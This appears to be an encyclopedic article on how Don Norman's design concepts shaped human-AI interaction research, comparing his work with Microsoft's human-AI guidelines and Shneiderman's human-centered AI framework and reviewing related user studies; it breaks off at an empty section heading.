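# Don Norman's Influence on Human-AI Interaction Research and Human-Centered AI

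## Norman's design concepts and early writing on software agents

Don Norman is an American cognitive scientist with degrees in engineering and psychology, a former Apple executive and a co-founder of the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group. His book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), soon retitled *The Design of Everyday Things*, gave interface designers much of the vocabulary they use to explain why people get stuck with doors, stoves and computers. Researchers have since adopted his terms in studies of how people use AI and in human-centered AI, the effort to build AI that strengthens people's abilities and keeps them in control. But Norman coined or adapted most of these terms for devices whose makers had fixed every rule of behavior in advance. Learned systems, which get their behavior from training on data, have no such fixed rules. Norman returned to the subject of AI in a 2026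 essay.

Norman's design concepts reflect his habit of looking for faults in equipment before blaming its users, which came partly from studying a nuclear accident. In "The Psychopathology of Everyday Things", the first chapter of the revised 2013 edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*, he recalls serving on a committee that studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The first analyses blamed the operators, but the committee found that the control rooms were so badly designed that error was inevitable.

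### Affordances, signifiers, constraints and feedback

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular user, whether or not the user notices it. The term comes from the perceptual psychologist J. J. Gibson, and people tend to miss that it refers to a relationship between an object and a user. A heavy chair affords lifting to a strong adult but not to a small child. A dial thermostat on a hallway wall affords turning to anyone who can reach and grip it.

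Designers adopted the word "affordance" but began using it for something else. They would draw a circle on a screen and say they had "put an affordance there". This habit provoked Norman to write *Affordance, Conventions, and Design* (1999), in which he objected that a touchscreen already affords touching everywhere, and the circle only shows where a touch will do something useful. Correcting people did not work, so in a 2008 column, *Signifiers, not affordances*, he told designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers, which are perceivable cues that tell the user which action is possible and where. By 2013 he had softened this a little, saying that design needs both ideas but that signifiers matter more to designers. The ridges on the thermostat's dial and the numbers around it are signifiers. A signifier can also be accidental, as when a late passenger finds an empty platform and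 concludes that the train has gone.

A constraint is a limit built into a design that makes a wrong action difficult or impossible. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman describes physical, cultural, semantic and logical constraints, and illustrates them with a fifteen-piece Lego motorcycle that people could assemble without instructions. Some pieces fit in only one place (physical), the red light goes at the back by custom (cultural), the rider has to face forward for the toy to make sense (semantic), and the last piece goes in the last gap (logical). A stop that keeps a thermostat's dial from passing 85°F is also a physical constraint. The strongest kind of constraint, which Norman calls a forcing function, blocks the next step until the user has done the previous one properly. For example, a microwave oven cuts its power when the door opens. People disable forcing functions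 that annoy them, so the designer has to keep the nuisance small.

Feedback is information sent back to the user about what an action did and what state the system is in. Norman wants it to be specific and fast, since even a tenth of a second's delay can disconcert people. He also criticizes excessive feedback, citing a dishwasher that beeps at three in the morning to signal that it has finished. A room takes a while to warm up after someone turns a thermostat's dial, so unless the device shows that the heating has come on, that person can't tell whether the action worked.

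### Conceptual models, mental models and the system image

Norman uses "conceptual model" for several related things. In the strict sense, it is the simplified account of how a system works that its design conveys. A mental model is what a particular user believes about how the system works, which may be wrong. The system image links the two and consists of everything a user can see or read of the system, including its controls, its manual and the maker's website. Because the designer is not there to explain the system, users have to rely on the system image to understand it.

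An ordinary thermostat does little to show people how it works. Norman describes a common belief that it works like a valve, so that turning it all the way up heats the room faster. In most homes it is an on-off switch. The heating runs at full power until the room reaches the set temperature and then stops, so the extreme setting saves no time and the room ends up too hot. Norman does not think people are foolish to believe the valve theory. It fits what they can observe, some devices do work that way, and the thermostat offers almost no evidence against it.

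Norman holds that a conceptual model need not be complete or even accurate, as long as it is useful. There are no folders inside a computer, but the folder picture helps people find their files. To convert Fahrenheit to Celsius in his head, Norman subtracts 30 and halves the result, instead of subtracting 32 and multiplying by 5/9. For 55°F, the shortcut gives 12.5°C and the exact rule gives 12.8°C, which is close enough for deciding whether to wear a sweater. He judges a model by whether it leads to the right behavior in the situation at hand. The thermostat model "It switches the heating on until the room reaches this number" passes this test even though it leaves out nearly all the engineering, while the valve theory fails it.

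A simplified model is valuable only while its assumptions hold. Norman gives the example of a person who works on files stored on remote servers but thinks of them as being on the computer. This model works until the connection drops. The text is then still on the screen, but the person cannot save it and cannot use the model to understand why.

The 2013 edition also discusses the Nest thermostat, which adapts to its user. It learns a household's daily pattern and lowers the temperature at bedtime without instruction. Norman praises it for conveying a good conceptual model. The display turns orange while heating and blue while cooling, and it predicts when the room will reach the target ("will be 72° in 20 minutes"). These features show what the thermostat is doing and what it will do next, but Norman mentions nothing on the display that explains why it chose ten o'clock as bedtime. That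 may not matter much for a thermostat, since anyone who dislikes the choice can turn the dial.

### The seven stages of action

Norman breaks an action into seven stages, one for the goal, three for carrying it out and three for judging the result.

| Stage | At the thermostat on a cold evening |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Get the room warm |
| 2. Plan | Use the heating instead of fetching a sweater |
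| 3. Specify | Decide to turn the dial clockwise to 70°F |
| 4. Perform | Turn it |
| 5. Perceive | Notice an orange display, or the sound of the furnace |
| 6. Interpret | Take this to mean that the heating is running |
| 7. Compare | Judge whether the room is getting warm enough |

In stages two to four, users cross the gulf of execution, the gap between what they want done and the actions the system accepts. Signifiers, constraints and good mapping (Norman's term for a clear correspondence between controls and the things they control) narrow this gulf. In stages five to seven, users cross the gulf of evaluation, the gap between what the system did and their ability to perceive and judge it. Feedback narrows this second gulf, and a good conceptual model helps users cross both.

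Norman calls the scheme simplified. People go through much of it without awareness, and most behavior skips some stages. The cycle can also begin with an event in the world instead of a goal. A self-adjusting thermostat often produces such events. When it turns the heating down, a resident who touched nothing starts at stage five and tries to work out what happened.

### Slips, mistakes and error-tolerant design

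Norman and the British psychologist James Reason divided human error into slips and mistakes. In a slip, the person has the right goal but performs the wrong action, such as pouring milk into coffee and then putting the cup in the refrigerator. In a mistake, the goal or plan is wrong, even if the person carries it out perfectly. For example, someone might turn a thermostat to its maximum to warm a room faster, wrongly believing that it controls the flow of heat like a valve.

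Slips are fairly easy to catch if there is feedback, since the result looks different from what the person intended. Mistakes are much harder to catch because every action agrees with the plan, so checking the actions only adds confidence. Norman describes driving his family from San Diego toward the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. They missed a turn and drove on for nearly two hours, explaining away the growing number of billboards for Las Vegas casinos.

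Error-tolerant design expects slips and mistakes and makes them hard to commit, easy to notice and easy to undo. Constraints make errors harder to commit, as do what Norman calls sensibility checks, in which the system compares a request with what is normal. He imagines a person who wants to send $1,000 to Korea, about a million won, and types the million into the dollar field. A bank system with such a check would flag a transfer so far above the customer's usual amounts. A thermostat could flag a request for 95°F in the same way. Norman thinks undo is perhaps the most powerful tool for recovering from errors, though he grants that some actions cannot be undone, and designers should make those harder to perform.

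Norman has much less faith in "Are you sure?" messages. Someone who starts to close a document through a slip of the fingers is surprised by the message and cancels. Someone who meant to close a document but has the wrong one active expects the message and clicks through without reading it. Confirmation therefore works tolerably against slips but poorly against mistakes. A better design displays the object being acted on as prominently as the action, or automatically keeps a copy.

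### Automation without feedback

Norman applied these ideas to machines that act on their own well before the revised book. He wrote *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk industries, and the Society's *Philosophical Transactions* published it in 1990. Many people then blamed accidents on "overautomation", arguing that operators who only watch a machine lose touch with it. Norman agreed that operators lose touch, but he attributed this to poor feedback rather than the amount of automation.

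In two of his three aviation cases, an autopilot masked a problem from the crew. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated silently until it reached its limit, and the plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. In the other case, from a 1987 safety report, the autopilot was masking an imbalance caused by a fuel leak, and the crew caught it because the second officer remarked on an odd gauge reading. The third case involved no automation. A commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated, and the first officer did not notice because this captain rarely answered anyway.

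Norman then used a thought experiment in which the captain hands control to either the autopilot or the first officer. Both are automation from the captain's point of view, but a first officer who had to keep correcting the plane would probably say so, and the captain would start looking for the cause. Norman concluded that autopilots had an "intermediate level of intelligence", enough to take over the flying but not enough to handle every abnormality or talk about it. He thought designers should make them either less or more intelligent.

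This argument is persuasive about silent compensation but weaker as a general claim. Norman had not yet tested his thought experiment, although he planned to. The comparison also assumes that crew members speak up, which they do not always do. In a United Airlines simulator study that he cites, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during landing approaches, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman's answer was that crews need better habits of calling out and responding.

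Norman acknowledged that he had little to offer as a fix. In the engine and fuel cases, the information was already in the cockpit, because the autopilot physically turned the control wheel. That cue was easy to miss, and in the fuel case the captain noticed the wheel only after the second officer had remarked on the gauge. In an informal simulator rerun of the fuel leak, a second officer who had read the accident report still failed to notice it. More alarms would make things worse. Norman wanted something like the ordinary chatter of a good crew, but he wrote that nobody yet knew how to get it from automatic devices. He also explained that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it, so the job looks finished.

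### The agents essay

In 1994, 25 years before Microsoft issued its guidelines for human-AI interaction, Norman applied these concerns to software agents, programs that act for a user without step-by-step instructions. His essay *How Might People Interact with Agents* appeared in *Communications of the ACM* and again in the 1997 book *Software Agents*. He expected the main difficulties to be social, not technical.

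The first is the feeling of control. Norman asked what would happen when automatic systems choose people's reading, rank their mail, "automatically answer mail", send messages and make appointments. He wrote that engineers must build a structure that guarantees control over the agents, and that users must also have reason to feel that the agents are under control. For the second requirement, he relied on a conceptual model that lets people understand an agent's actions in context. As part of this, he said users should be able to find out what an agent has done on their behalf, and private matters should stay private. An agent should take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission, and the user should always be able to trace the sequence of acts and undo any that were unwarranted. Norman added that "we don't yet know how to do this."

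The demands are harder to meet given Norman's own account of error. A request for permission is a confirmation message, and people approve expected confirmation messages without reading them. Undo is better, but it cannot take back an email that someone has already read.

Norman also wanted agents to hide complexity while revealing their underlying operations. Drivers are happy to forget about the choke and the spark advance, which cars now control automatically. He guessed that people would at first want a report of everything an agent did but would later find this annoying, so they should be able to reduce the reporting while keeping the full record available on request. He compared this to bank records, which many people want to be able to review each month even though they seldom find an error. He seems right about what people want, but it is less clear that reducing the reporting is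 safe. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system lost its satellite signal and switched to estimating position from speed and direction. The only sign was a tiny "dr" on the display, for dead reckoning. The crew had stopped making the normal checks after years of flawless performance, and the ship ran aground.

Norman warned that people greatly overestimate what a system can do as soon as it seems slightly human. If it recognizes spoken words, they assume it understands language. A face and a friendly voice make this worse. He saw no moral problem in a human-like agent as long as there was no deception, but he thought users should be able to refuse one and that the system image should accurately show what the agent can do.

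Norman discussed safeguards and privacy together when he wrote about email. An agent might arrive inside a message, and the recipient might not know it was there. He had seen a demonstration in which an agent embedded in an email asked permission to search the recipient's address book and then sent the results back to the sender. The demonstration was benign, but Norman pointed out that the request could just as easily describe one thing while the agent did another, so asking permission would not protect the recipient.

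The remaining question was how to tell an agent what to do. Proposals at the time included simple programming languages, demonstration, in which the agent would watch a user do a task and then do it for them, and agents that would instruct themselves by observing people and deciding how to help. Norman found none satisfactory. The tasks people had in mind, such as scheduling events or making payments, depend on other activities outside the agent's control, and professional programmers already found that kind of coordination very hard.

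## What Microsoft's guidelines and Shneiderman's book took from Norman

Norman did not know how people should instruct an agent, but in *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction* (1998), Michael Lewis used a version of Norman's model of action, published in 1984, to classify research on software agents. Lewis saw two metaphors behind most interfaces, the environment and the agent. In an environment, the user works directly on a model of the task, for example by dragging a file into a folder. An agent is an intermediary that responds to requests. He argued that many different agent projects had each automated one of Norman's stages of action or evaluation. For instance, a program that anticipates the user's next command takes over some of the planning and specifying. Lewis expected more from systems that worked on several stages at once.

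Lewis named Norman's model and built a classification on it, so Lewis certainly drew on Norman. Most of the later evidence of influence is weaker. A citation shows that writers knew a work and connected it to a particular point, but they may have found the point elsewhere first. Shared content is weaker evidence than a citation, because people who watch users struggle with the same machines can arrive at the same advice independently. It is stronger evidence when the wording is unusual or the dates rule out other explanations.

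### How Microsoft compiled its guidelines

The best-documented case is a set of 18 guidelines from Microsoft. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) started with 168 candidates from industry products and guidelines, public articles and research papers. Three team members grouped these into 35 concepts. The team then dropped concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too tied to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not specific to AI ("display output effectively"), which left 20 draft guidelines.

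The last of these filters removed whatever was not specific to AI. Much of the advice in *The Design of Everyday Things* applies to any device, so the filter would have excluded it no matter who wrote it. The absence of Norman's general principles from the final list is therefore poor evidence against his influence.

Eleven team members next looked for examples of the 20 draft guidelines in 13 AI products and features. They merged some drafts, split one into three and cut others that couldn't be observed in an interface. One draft, "informing the user when to take control", was close to what Norman had wanted from autopilots. The team found few products that did this and folded it into a broader guideline about what a system should do when it is unsure. This round produced 18 guidelines. After a study in which 49 practitioners looked for them in real products, the team reworded nine, and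 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

The final list orders its 18 guidelines by when they apply as a person uses a product. G1 and G2 apply at first use, G3 to G6 during normal interaction, G7 to G11 when the system is wrong, and G12 to G18 over time. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* web page still presents all 18 as best practices.

### Where the guidelines cite Norman and Horvitz

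Amershi and colleagues cite two works by Norman for different purposes. They pair Norman's 1988 book with a 1990 paper by Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich on heuristic evaluation, a method in which evaluators check an interface against a list of usability rules. They cite the book and the paper as examples of established rules that AI can break. One rule is consistency. An autocomplete feature may suggest different words after an update to its language model, and a search engine may give two people different results for the same query. Another rule is error prevention, which is hard when the system's own guesses are often wrong. Amershi and colleagues treat the book as part of the older standard and do not present it as a source for the new guidelines.

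Norman's 1994 essay on agents is a more likely source. Amershi and colleagues credit Norman and the researcher Kristina Höök with recommending safeguards against unwanted actions, such as verification steps and limits on autonomy. They also cite the essay, along with work by Höök and Anthony Jameson, for the advice to manage users' expectations. In the first draft, that advice was a single guideline, "Set appropriate expectations", which the team later split into G1 (make clear what the system can do) and G2 (make clear how well it can do it).

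The draft's explanatory note begins "Set accurate expectations", and Norman's essay lists "providing accurate expectations" among its themes. The phrase is too ordinary to show that the team borrowed it from him, and they had also collected other sources on the subject, including a 2017 article by Kathy Baxter on meeting user expectations for AI. Norman's essay was one of several places where they could have found the idea, and probably the earliest of those they cite for it.

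Eric Horvitz's documented influence on Microsoft's guidelines is much larger than Norman's. Amershi and colleagues call his 1999 principles the closest earlier work to their own and report that 8 of the 18 guidelines map to them. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects themselves. His example was LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings. G7 (support efficient invocation) and G10 (scope services when in doubt) closely resemble two of his principles, which are to let users call up a service and to match the scope of its actions to the system's confidence.

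Horvitz also gave designers a way to calculate when a system should act and when it should wait for the user. As a made-up example, suppose a correct calendar entry saves a user one minute and an unwanted one takes three minutes to clear up. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the entry, acting saves time on average only when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 3, or when *p* exceeds 75%. Norman's essay has nothing comparable. Amershi and colleagues left this principle out because the calculation happens inside the model and can't be seen by inspecting the interface.

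The count of eight deserves some caution because Horvitz co-wrote the 2019 paper and was likely to notice matches with his own principles. Nobody on the team reports making the same comparison with Norman's. The table below attempts a small part of that comparison. Its matches are an interpretation and do not come from Amershi and colleagues.

| Guideline | Norman's concept | How close the match is |
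|---|---|---|
| G1. Make clear what the system can do | Conceptual model | Close. Norman wanted the system image to show an agent's abilities accurately. |
| G2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Conceptual model | Partial. The model now has to include how often the system fails. |
| G8. Support efficient dismissal | Error-tolerant design | Partial. The error is usually the system's, not the user's. |
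| G9. Support efficient correction | Error-tolerant design | Close, with the same difference about whose error it is. |
| G11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Feedback | Partial. Norman's feedback covers results and current state more than reasons. |
| G16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Feedback | Close, but the consequences include the system's future behavior. |

These matches are real but loose. None of the 18 guidelines contains the words "affordance", "signifier", "gulf" or "conceptual model". G15 includes the phrase "granular feedback", but it means feedback from the user to the system, while Norman used "feedback" for information the system gives the user. Applied to the Nest thermostat, G11 would require an explanation of why the device chose a particular bedtime, which Norman's account of the thermostat left out.

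Two of the most specific requirements in Norman's essay, explicit permission for expensive actions and a traceable record of what an agent does, have no guideline of their own. If the team had worked mainly from his essay, it would probably have kept both in some form.

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* that Google's 113 guidelines gave more attention to training data and models, Apple's 59 leaned toward a smooth user experience, and Microsoft devoted nearly 40% of its list to expectations and mental models. They suggest that Microsoft's emphasis comes from its academic method, which favors subjects that researchers already study. Norman helped make mental models one of those subjects, but the percentage doesn't measure his contribution separately from everyone else's.

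### Shneiderman's framework

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, published *Human-Centered AI* in 2022. His central argument is that designers have wrongly treated automation and human control as opposite ends of one line. The best-known version is a 1978 scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, which runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. On such a scale, every step toward automation reduces the user's control.

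Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that he labeled an extract from the forthcoming book, replaced the line with two separate dimensions. He illustrated them with four ways of giving a hospital patient pain medicine:

- With low automation and low control, a drip bag delivers a fixed amount.
- With high automation and low control, a machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and sensor readings, although the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
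- With low automation and high control, the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. A lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total prevent an overdose.
- With high automation and high control, the patient still squeezes a trigger, but sensors and machine learning set suitable doses. The patient can learn why there are limits, and staff in a control center watch over hundreds of devices.

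Shneiderman usually prefers the fourth combination, but an airbag has to act before anyone can intervene, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's designers were so confident in the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control system that they left it out of the user manual, and pilots had no training in how to override it. A car that lets a drunk driver start the engine gives people too much control.

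The framework is useful against the assumption that human control must always fall as automation rises, but it is less clear that the two dimensions are fully independent. In the fourth design, the patient decides when to ask for medicine and the machine sets the dose. Similarly, in Shneiderman's favorite example, the phone camera, the photographer frames the picture and the camera sets the exposure. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), he describes combining automation of some tasks with human control of others. A device as a whole can have high automation and high human control, but for a single decision, more automation often still means less control.

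There is also no agreed way to place a product on the grid. Shneiderman treats spelling correction as a good example of automation that keeps users in control, while *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, puts a word processor with a spell-checker in the corner for low automation and low human control. In his draft, Shneiderman calls for objective measures of both dimensions.

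The book also recommends four design metaphors in place of more human-like ones, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022). Shneiderman prefers supertools, which extend a user's abilities, to intelligent agents that think like people. He prefers tele-bots, which people operate from a distance, to robot teammates. He prefers control centers, where people supervise automated work, to systems that run on assurances of their own reliability. He also prefers active appliances, such as dishwashers and robot vacuum cleaners, to social robots with faces and emotional conversation.

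The control-center idea includes audit trails, which are records that let people retrace an automated system's steps after something has gone wrong. This is close to Norman's 1994 demand that users be able to trace an agent's acts, but the purposes differ somewhat. Norman had in mind a user who wants to check on an agent and undo what it did. Shneiderman modeled audit trails on civil aviation's flight data recorders, and he wants organizations to study failures and near misses to improve the next design.

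### The case for borrowing

On a first reading, Shneiderman's 2020 draft seems to owe Norman a good deal. Shneiderman asks for informative feedback on every action and for reversible actions. He recommends interlocks, such as the one that keeps a self-cleaning oven shut above 600°F, and warns that badly designed ones annoy people. "Interlock" is an older engineering name for what Norman calls a forcing function. Shneiderman also writes that "human mistakes" are failures of design, which is probably Norman's best-known view.

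Yet the draft credits none of this to Norman. He appears neither in the references nor among the 24 people Shneiderman thanks for comments. Shneiderman cites the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby for the point about human mistakes, and includes "affordances", without a source, in a list of ways to prevent deadly errors. He uses the word more loosely than Norman, for whom an object can have affordances for deadly actions as well as safe ones. Designers had been using it loosely for decades, so its appearance shows at most that Norman's vocabulary had become common among them. The draft covers the two-dimensional framework but not the four metaphors, so the missing credit is evidence only about the framework.

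A missing citation could also mean that an author has forgotten an influence or thinks it too obvious to mention. The two men knew each other. In *Encounters with HCI pioneers*, Norman recalls that Shneiderman was active in the "pre-history days" of research on human-computer interaction. The dates are stronger evidence against borrowing than the missing citation.

Shneiderman did not need Norman's book to write the 2020 draft's main interface rules. The rules call for a continuous display of objects and actions and for "rapid, incremental, and reversible actions". They repeat his 1997 paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* almost word for word. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, a debate with Maes from the same year, he said that he had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for existing systems in which people selected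 things by pointing, got immediate feedback and took rapid, reversible steps. He published an article on the idea in 1983 and a textbook later in the decade. Norman's model of action dates from 1984 and *The Psychology of Everyday Things* from 1988.

Shneiderman's work also influenced Norman. In 1986 Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Norman published a chapter on direct manipulation in *User Centered System Design*, a book that Norman edited with Stephen Draper. Shneiderman had already named this kind of interface and described what such systems had in common. The chapter used the gulfs of execution and evaluation to give a psychological account of why they worked. Dragging a file to a folder, for example, feels direct because the action closely resembles the intention and the result is visible at once. Shneiderman cited the chapter in a 1997 paper, so his later ideas may owe something to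 Norman's explanation, but the rules came before it.

Other evidence also suggests that Shneiderman's framework developed separately from Norman's work. In his 2022 talk *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman traced it to his own textbook, whose first edition discussed "balancing" automation and human control and whose sixth, in 2016, discussed ensuring human control while increasing automation. The HFES reviewer finds many of the book's points in 40 years of human factors research that began with aviation psychologists such as Earl Wiener. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* places the book in the tradition of Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to augment human intellect.

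Even the thermostat, an example both writers use, suggests that Shneiderman worked independently of Norman. Norman faults the ordinary thermostat because it lets people believe that a higher setting heats the room faster. In the 2020 draft, Shneiderman presents a simple thermostat as a success because residents can see the temperature and the setting and can hear the heating come on. He does not mention the mistaken belief, which a writer working from Norman's chapter would probably have addressed.

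### Norman and Shneiderman on agents

Norman and Shneiderman agreed about much of what users need but disagreed about agents. The 1997 book *Software Agents* contained both Norman's essay and a chapter by Shneiderman, *Direct manipulation versus agents*. Norman wrote that agents were "here to stay" and might free people from "the tedium of direct manipulation", the style of interface Shneiderman had spent years promoting.

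Shneiderman doubted that a computer could work out what people wanted from their behavior or from vague requests. In his 1997 paper he argued that even occasional surprises do serious damage. When software rearranges a user's menus, the user has to stop, work out what happened and wonder what will change next. Asking permission first does not fully solve this, because the question also interrupts the user. He also thought that advocates of agents avoided the question of who is responsible when an agent fails. He proposed control panels that would let users set up automatic processes themselves.

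Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, his opponent in the debate, replied that people would have to delegate. Computers had once held a limited number of files, put there by their owners. The World Wide Web was vast, had no fixed structure and changed constantly, and many of its new users could not program a video recorder. Maes had the stronger argument here, since no display can show a person everything on the web, but it does not resolve Shneiderman's question about responsibility.

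Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. When a colleague took pictures with it at one of the debates, most came out blurred because he did not know that the camera focused on a small area in the center. Shneiderman used this as an example, blaming his own poor instructions, the photographer, and perhaps the manufacturer, for failing to provide feedback. This last criticism resembles Norman's. In the 2020 draft, Shneiderman praises phone cameras that let people touch the point they want in focus.

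The disagreement was still going in 2024, when Norman described a "big debate" with his friend Shneiderman on Product Powwow's podcast episode *Don Norman* (2024). They differ over ElliQ, a talking device for isolated people, most of them old and ill. It reminds them to take their pills, urges them to go to an exercise class and offers to call their daughter. By Norman's account, Shneiderman objects that nobody can have a real relationship with a machine. Norman, who has advised the company that makes the device, said he did not want to argue that point, because some of these people have no alternative and the device is better than nothing. Their views may be closer than this suggests. According to the HFES reviewer, Shneiderman accepts in his book that social robots could be valuable companions for older people, though he would still rather see designers build appliances.

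## What product inspections and user experiments show

Norman argued mostly from accidents, everyday devices and thought experiments, and Shneiderman often argued from products such as phone cameras. Tests of Microsoft's 18 guidelines provide some of the missing evidence on whether such design rules help people use AI, since several of the guidelines overlap with Norman's concepts. Other researchers have changed what people know about an AI system and measured how they respond to it.

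### The inspection of 20 products

Amershi and colleagues tested whether their guidelines applied to real products by asking 49 practitioners to inspect 20 popular ones, two in each of ten categories such as email, navigation and voice assistants. Each practitioner examined one AI feature, such as a music app's recommendations, and looked for examples of it following or breaking each guideline. The practitioners rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied".

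After the team removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 examples remained. The practitioners judged that 313 followed a guideline, 277 broke one, and 89 were neutral. They said the guideline did not apply to the other 106.

Products usually made clear what they could do (G1). They did much worse at showing how often they made mistakes (G2) and why they had acted as they did (G11). G11 was among the most frequently violated guidelines, and practitioners seldom said that it did not apply. One practitioner complained that a navigation app always called its suggested route the best without giving the criteria. In Norman's terms, such an app leaves a gulf of evaluation, because the driver can see the route but has little basis for judging it.

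The counts are good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to many products, but not that following them helps users. A practitioner who notices a missing explanation has shown that a designer could add one. Nobody in the study tried a task with and without the explanation, so the counts cannot show that users would read it or choose better routes. Amershi and colleagues cite work by Andrea Bunt and colleagues suggesting that explanations may matter less for low-stakes uses such as music recommendations. Yet one practitioner recorded a violation because a music app did not explain why it had recommended a song.

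The payment scheme may also have inflated the number of examples, because participants earned at least $50 and could earn up to $20 more by sending screenshots of the guideline applications and violations they found. The paper cites Norman, but the practitioners checked products against Microsoft's guidelines, so the study tests his concepts only where a guideline matches one.

### Experiments with described products

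Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) tested the guidelines with ordinary users in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. They ran 18 experiments, one for each guideline, on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two failed because participants did not perceive the intended difference between the products. The other 16 had 1,043 participants who passed the attention checks, between 60 and 69 in each.

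Each participant read short descriptions, called vignettes, of two fictional products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and others read that both worked well only sometimes. All participants rated each product on measures such as control, trust and usefulness, then said which they would prefer to use.

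Overall, 87% preferred the product that followed the guideline. The table gives the preference in each experiment and one of the effects on ratings. The effect size is roughly the share of variation in ratings due to following the guideline. Li and colleagues call 0.02 small, 0.13 medium and 0.26 large.

| Guideline | Preferred the product that followed it | One reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| G1. Make clear what the system can do | 86% | Perceived performance, 0.02 |
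| G3. Time services based on context | 81% | Feeling in control, 0.16 |
| G4. Show contextually relevant information | 61% | None as large as 0.02 |
| G5. Match relevant social norms | 74% | Feeling secure, 0.02 |
| G6. Mitigate social biases | 94% | Trust, 0.30 |
| G7. Support efficient invocation | 97% | Feeling in control, 0.21 |
| G8. Support efficient dismissal | 92% | Feeling in control, 0.23 |
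| G9. Support efficient correction | 93% | Feeling in control, 0.32 |
| G10. Scope services when in doubt | 94% | Feeling in control, 0.20 |
| G11. Make clear why the system did what it did | 98% | Trust, 0.14 |
| G12. Remember recent interactions | 87% | Usefulness, 0.02 |
| G13. Learn from user behavior | 82% | Usefulness, 0.17 |
| G14. Update and adapt cautiously | 81% | Feeling in control, 0.09 |
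| G15. Encourage granular feedback | 91% | Small effects on most measures |
| G17. Provide global controls | 89% | Feeling in control, 0.10 |
| G18. Notify users about changes | 90% | Feeling secure, 0.04 |

The experiments used different products and features, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing one guideline with another. They cite Norman once, listing a 1983 paper of his among several sets of general design principles.

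The experiment on correction (G9) comes closest to Norman's error-tolerant design. It compared two products that suggested layouts for presentation slides, only one of which let users change a layout after choosing it. Unsurprisingly, participants felt much more in control with that product. The result confirms that people want to be able to correct an AI's work, but it can't show whether they would notice when the work needs correcting.

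For G11, the vignettes described a spreadsheet program that recommended charts. All but one of the 65 participants preferred the version that offered an explanation, and they trusted it more. They only read that an explanation was available and never saw one, so it could not have narrowed the gulf of evaluation. Li and colleagues find this result worrying because it suggests that a product could gain trust by offering an explanation that tells the user nothing.

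Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, reanalyzed data from 1,016 of the participants according to how they approach technology, including how willing they are to take risks with it. In the explanation experiment, both cautious and risk-tolerant people felt more in control when an explanation was available, but almost all of those who still did not feel in control were cautious. Anderson and colleagues suggest that knowing about the explanation was enough for the risk-tolerant participants, while the cautious ones may have needed to read it. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

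In the vignettes for G1, one presentation coach listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words, while the other said only that it would improve the user's style. Most participants preferred the list, but some took it to mean that the first coach could do more. A more specific description may therefore raise expectations as well as make them more accurate, though none of the effects on ratings was statistically significant.

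### What the two failed experiments show

The failed experiments tested G2 and G16, which both have some connection to Norman's ideas. In the G2 experiment, one product described its slide designs as ones the user "might like" and the other as ones the user "will like". Of the 60 participants who passed the attention check, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart. Another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product would perform.

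In the earlier inspection, a practitioner counted a very similar hedge in a music app, "we think you'll like", as a clear application of G2. The practitioner had the guideline at hand and was looking for examples of it, whereas users have only the system image. Most of Li's participants inferred nothing about reliability from a single cautious word. This difference is a good reason not to rely on expert inspection alone.

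For G16, both products had buttons for liking or disliking a suggestion. After a click, one displayed a message and the other briefly changed the button's color. Li and colleagues had intended the color change to give no information about consequences, but 47 of 62 participants pointed out that it gave them some. Seventeen preferred the color version. One of them wanted the message the first time and only the color after that, much as Norman had guessed in 1994 about reports from agents.

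### Why reactions to a description are weaker evidence than use

A person reading a vignette has no task to finish and cannot overlook a mistake. The description also draws attention to the one feature under test, which a busy user might never notice. In most of the 16 experiments, it made little difference whether participants read that the products usually worked or only sometimes worked. Li and colleagues think reading a sentence about mistakes did not frustrate participants the way dealing with mistakes would have.

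They also defend the method, which takes few enough resources to use before anyone builds a product. They cite studies in other fields in which answers to vignettes predicted real behavior, but acknowledge that researchers still need to show this for people interacting with computers. Their participants were also more favorable to AI than the American public, so the trust ratings may be somewhat high.

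Even a perfect prediction of which product people prefer would not show whether that product leads to better results. The email vignettes for G3 show that people don't always prefer the product that gives them more control. One program held back notifications when it sensed the user was busy, and participants on average felt more in control with it, even though it made the decision for them. Five people preferred the other program because they wanted that control themselves.

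### Earlier experiments on expectations and explanations

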